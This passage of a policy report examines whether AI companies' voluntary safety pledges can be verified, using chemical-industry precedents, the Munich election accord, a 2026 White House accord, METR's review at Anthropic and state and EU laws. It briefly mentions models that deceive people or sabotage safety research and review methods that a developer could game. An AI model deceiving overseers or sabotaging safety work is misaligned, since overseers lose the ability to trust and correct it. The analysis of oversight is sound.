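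Every plant in Vidovic and Khanna's study belonged to a parent company that had pledged. If head offices told all their plants to cut, the researchers would have found no difference between plants even if the pledges had worked. Comparing these plants with ones whose owners never joined avoids that problem, but companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't. On balance, 33/50 probably caused some of the fall, though much less than the EPA's totals suggest.

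### Could anyone measure AI safety in the same way?

Most AI safety practices have no standard unit comparable to a pound of toluene, which is the same substance in Ohio and in Texas. Comparing different chemicals is harder, and King and Lenox's toxicity weights correlated only loosely with a newer EPA set (0.43, where 1 would be perfect). But they could repeat the analysis with another set of weights, and their findings held.

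AI testers have no agreed way to weight problems by severity, so nobody can say how many jailbreaks are as bad as one model that helps with a pathogen. The number of problems found also depends on how hard the company looked, so a target to halve it would reward careless testing. Careful reporting may have made some chemical companies look dirtier, which would be a milder version of the same problem.

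Companies could put numbers on parts of the 2023 pledges, such as the share of major releases that outside experts tested, or how many employees can copy the weights. If a company pledged to halve the number of employees with that access, the figures would show whether it had kept the pledge. But these numbers, like the practices in the Responsible Care codes, measure effort, and a company could improve all of them without making its models much safer. No public record shows what the numbers were in July 2023, so a later researcher would also have no baseline. King and Lenox, who studied one of the most closely measured industries in the country, warned that elsewhere a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

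### The Munich election accord

The closest parallel in technology is an accord on AI and elections that companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The 27 signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had signed the White House commitments. They made eight promises about deceptive AI-generated election content, including promises to detect it, assess their models for election risks and be open with the public about their policies.

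A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported on three occasions. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, 85 per cent gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website that September. The Center asked all 27 for evidence in December, and 12 replied. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

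A powerful senator probably gets more answers than a research institute. But he also asked first, before the American election, and by December some companies may have felt they had already answered.

On average, the replies covered 66 per cent of the eight promises, and their quality varied. Google told Warner about a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, which an outsider could look up. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did. Stability AI said it belonged to an industry group but named no particular contribution to it.

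The Center also published the letters it received. Some of them discuss the 2023 commitments, because the Center had asked companies that signed both agreements about both. Ellen Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described the company's security products, red-teaming and watermarks but did not mention elections. Google responded to the White House pledges one by one. On model weights, it described its security framework, central security teams and a new industry coalition, but did not say whether it had the insider-threat programme that the pledge requires.

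The Brennan Center graded the companies on their own accounts without verifying them. It had little choice, since the accord set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies. Its review therefore shows how much companies chose to report, but not whether the promise changed what they did. The elections themselves are also weak evidence of whether it did. The Center noted no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but that could be because the companies kept their promises, because few people tried to use it, or because such content persuades fewer voters than many had feared.

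Election pledges should be easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because much of the promised work happens in public. A researcher can see whether a platform labels a fake video of a candidate, but not who can copy a company's model weights.

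## What would make a safety pledge checkable, and which rules now do so?

A safety pledge is checkable if its wording defines what counts as keeping it and someone outside the company can get the evidence. The White House accord of September 2026 improves on the 2023 commitments by bringing in outside auditors, but each company picks its auditors and decides what they may see. The EU AI Act goes further because officials can demand information from a company and test its models themselves.

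### How to write a pledge that someone can check

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from scoring the 2023 commitments. A pledge should state precisely its goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. It should fit the companies that sign, either by naming them or by applying to one layer of the industry, such as the firms that train models. And it should let the public verify the result, for instance through the six-month reports the researchers suggest. They found that another set of White House commitments, made in 2024 on image-based sexual abuse, already followed some of this advice.

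The red-teaming pledge would have been easier to check if its wording had been more specific. Suppose the companies had promised that before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, they would give the final version to at least two outside testers for 20 working days, and would publish the testers' names and the dates within a week of release. A reporter could check most of that by phoning the testers. This would settle whether the testing took place, though not whether it was any good.

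This approach works less well for the security of model weights, because publishing the details would help a thief. A precise pledge on weights would instead have to promise a confidential audit with a published verdict.

### What six companies signed in September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Every company except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this one.

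The companies made four commitments, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full:

1. They will run "robust" internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
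2. They will give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. They will bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. They will set up an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and to make sure that problems are fixed.

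The 2023 commitments contained nothing like the third and fourth of these. But as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC, the agency best placed to act on a broken promise.

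The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House's AI task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker, since the White House says only that the companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by the end of January to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

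These dates make the accord easier to check, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. If a company falsely claimed to have one, the FTC would have a clearer deception case than almost any of the 2023 pledges could have given it. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

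The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before they are required to have any standards for the auditors to apply. Government advice may come later still. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers in October to study "model control and accountability", among other subjects. The task force's own 120-day window runs until about mid-February.

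### Who would the auditor work for?

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The accord's text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), uses the words "partner with", and the December statement uses "hire". Neither document, as reported, specifies who pays, but companies normally pay the auditors they hire.

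The signatories also left open what the auditor may see. A company could sign a contract that gives the auditor a real right to read every test result and access log, or one that offers only a few documents and a guided tour. Outsiders would not know which, because the accord does not require companies to publish the contract.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not give the government or the public a copy, although the companies wrote that the four layers of control would give the public confidence in their technology. A conscientious board could act on a critical report, for example by delaying a launch, but a board could also disagree with the report and file it without anyone outside the company finding out.

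Another weakness is that the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A company that intends to test each model for an afternoon would meet this standard by doing so. The auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much the same problem. The minimum standards due in January could help, but the companies are setting those too.

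The accord also leaves out much of what the companies promised in 2023. Its controls cover models' capabilities and behaviour. It doesn't mention limits on who can copy model weights, so even an excellent audit under the accord could miss the pledge that is hardest to check from outside. A company could satisfy the third commitment with an "evaluator" who tests models but never examines how the company stores them.

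Some of the most detailed criticism has come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord encouraging but objected that it does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor might help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them, or agree to a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties and explain what they left out.

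An executive at A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules for auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market would protect careful auditors from being "undercut" by careless ones.

Both firms would benefit from such rules, which would increase demand for accredited audits and keep out cheaper competitors. But their main point is correct, since the accord doesn't define an independent auditor. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that doesn't sell audits, had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it wrote that independent evaluations presented as audits would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

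In the earlier example with invented numbers, passing a strict inspection raised an observer's confidence in a company from 60 to 93 per cent. That increase depends on the auditor's strictness. Suppose companies pick a friendlier auditor, who passes 60 per cent of the 40 non-compliant companies instead of 10 per cent. Then 57 compliant and 24 non-compliant companies pass, and confidence rises only to 70 per cent (57/81), little more than the 64 per cent after a reassuring statement.

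### Is self-policing a reasonable start?

The accord's supporters see it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said it left other questions unanswered. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

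Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, arguing in comments to NPR that Duball quotes that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026) summed up the companies' terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The supporters have a point, because a company that has hired an auditor and set up a board committee will find it easier to comply with a later audit law. But the White House also called the 2023 commitments a first step, and Congress never followed them with legislation.

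Trump gave the models' complexity as a practical reason for self-policing, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." That fairly describes the shortage of skilled inspectors, but outsiders had already been working inside one of the six companies for seven weeks when he said it.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models,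 which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. One measure, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, gave a factor of 1.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

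The 2023 pledges do not cover the speed of research. But METR could compare what a company told the public with what it had written privately, which no outside checker of those pledges had managed.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

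METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out this doubt. An inspector could check the red-teaming pledge the same way, by comparing a system card with the test results behind it.

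Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That is the kind of evidence that most needs a second opinion, which nobody outside Anthropic and METR can give.

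METR's terms limited the harm that redactions could do. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The 2026 accord does not guarantee auditors the right to make any of these disclosures.

An unpaid reviewer is not completely independent either, because it may want the company to invite it back. METR (2026) nevertheless criticised Anthropic in May, finding that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

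A more basic limit is that Anthropic chose to let METR in and supplied the material. A company with something serious to hide could decline to take part. METR also acknowledged, around the time of its earlier review of another Anthropic report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### What the state laws add

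California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Large AI developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophes. They may not make misleading statements about whether they comply. Each company still writes its own framework, but it can now be fined for ignoring it.

An early test of SB 53 came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This programming model was the first that OpenAI had rated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking the law. The group said the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that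 OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI denied this and said it was "confident in our compliance". It admitted that its framework was ambiguously worded, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

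Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already had the best scores in the world on tests of completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

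California's Attorney General can investigate a case like this, but the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was doing so. Nobody had established a violation when Nolan's article appeared. To prove one, the state would have to show what the framework required, that the model was autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards, and which safeguards OpenAI had used. The framework is public, but most of the evidence on autonomy and safeguards is inside the company, and the state may have to hire technical experts to judge it.

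The law therefore changed the penalty OpenAI could face for a breach much more than it changed what outsiders could see. A similar complaint about the 2023 commitments would have ended with the company's denial, but SB 53 allows penalties that could reach millions of dollars. Unfortunately, the law also favours companies that write vague frameworks, because it is harder to prove that a company broke one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires very little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided it is honest about it.

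New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The 72-hour limit is easy to apply once an incident is known, but officials still have to discover incidents that companies don't report.

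Illinois is trying to address that gap with audits. Its law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such duty in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A legal memo, *AI Audits*, argues that publishing documents is not enough and repeated outside audits would give regulators, insurers and customers something they could trust. The memo compares several proposals, including an earlier Illinois bill with terms on the auditor's independence, access and publication. Those terms matter as much as the duty itself, because a compulsory audit won't reveal much more than a voluntary one if the company can hide the important records from its auditor.

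### What European officials can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must run adversarial and other tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties largely overlap with the 2023 pledges on red-teaming and weight security.

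Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through the developer's interface or by examining the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

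The expectation that developers of these models will hire outside auditors comes from a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself does not require outside auditors, contrary to Miller's description. According to *AI Audits*, the code provides for independent external evaluations of models and external reviews of security.

No American government body has an equivalent set of powers for AI, although the FTC could have demanded documents about the 2023 pledges. A European official could ask a company for its test plans, raw results and list of people with access to the weights, and compare them with what it had published. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026, and they will achieve little if officials lack the staff or the will to use them.

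### Have any of these laws ended the 2023 commitments?

The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord is voluntary, so it is not a regulation and cannot have ended the commitments.

SB 53 overlaps with several of the pledges but does not replace those on bug bounties, watermarks and research on social problems. State laws also apply mainly to large developers. A small signatory such as Stability AI would probably fall below New York's revenue threshold, so New York's law could arguably end OpenAI's commitments but not Stability AI's.

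The EU AI Act comes closest in substance, since it also has rules on marking AI-generated content, but the drafters in Washington were probably not thinking of European law. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation, which suggests that it expected Congress to write the replacement.

So none of these laws clearly ends the commitments as a whole. A company could more plausibly argue that a particular pledge has lapsed, such as its red-teaming pledge for a model it sells in Europe, but it would then have to follow the stricter rule that replaced the pledge.

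The table compares the main instruments by the four things that checking and enforcing a pledge require.

| Instrument | Standard | Access to evidence | Skill | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Mostly vague | None beyond what companies publish | Nobody had the job | None |
| 2026 accord | Clear dates, but controls only have to work "as intended" | Whatever the company allows its auditor | Depends on the auditor the company picks | None stated |
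| METR's work at Anthropic | METR's own questions | Staff and internal data, by invitation | High | Publicity |
| California's SB 53 | The company's own framework | Published documents, and more if the state investigates | The state may need outside experts | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company's own framework, plus a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents | Published frameworks and incident reports | The state may need outside experts | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation |
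| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | A compulsory audit every year | Through an independent auditor | Depends on the auditor | Skipping the audit breaks the law |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties, with detail in a code of practice | Documents, information and the model itself | Commission staff and experts they appoint | Large fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
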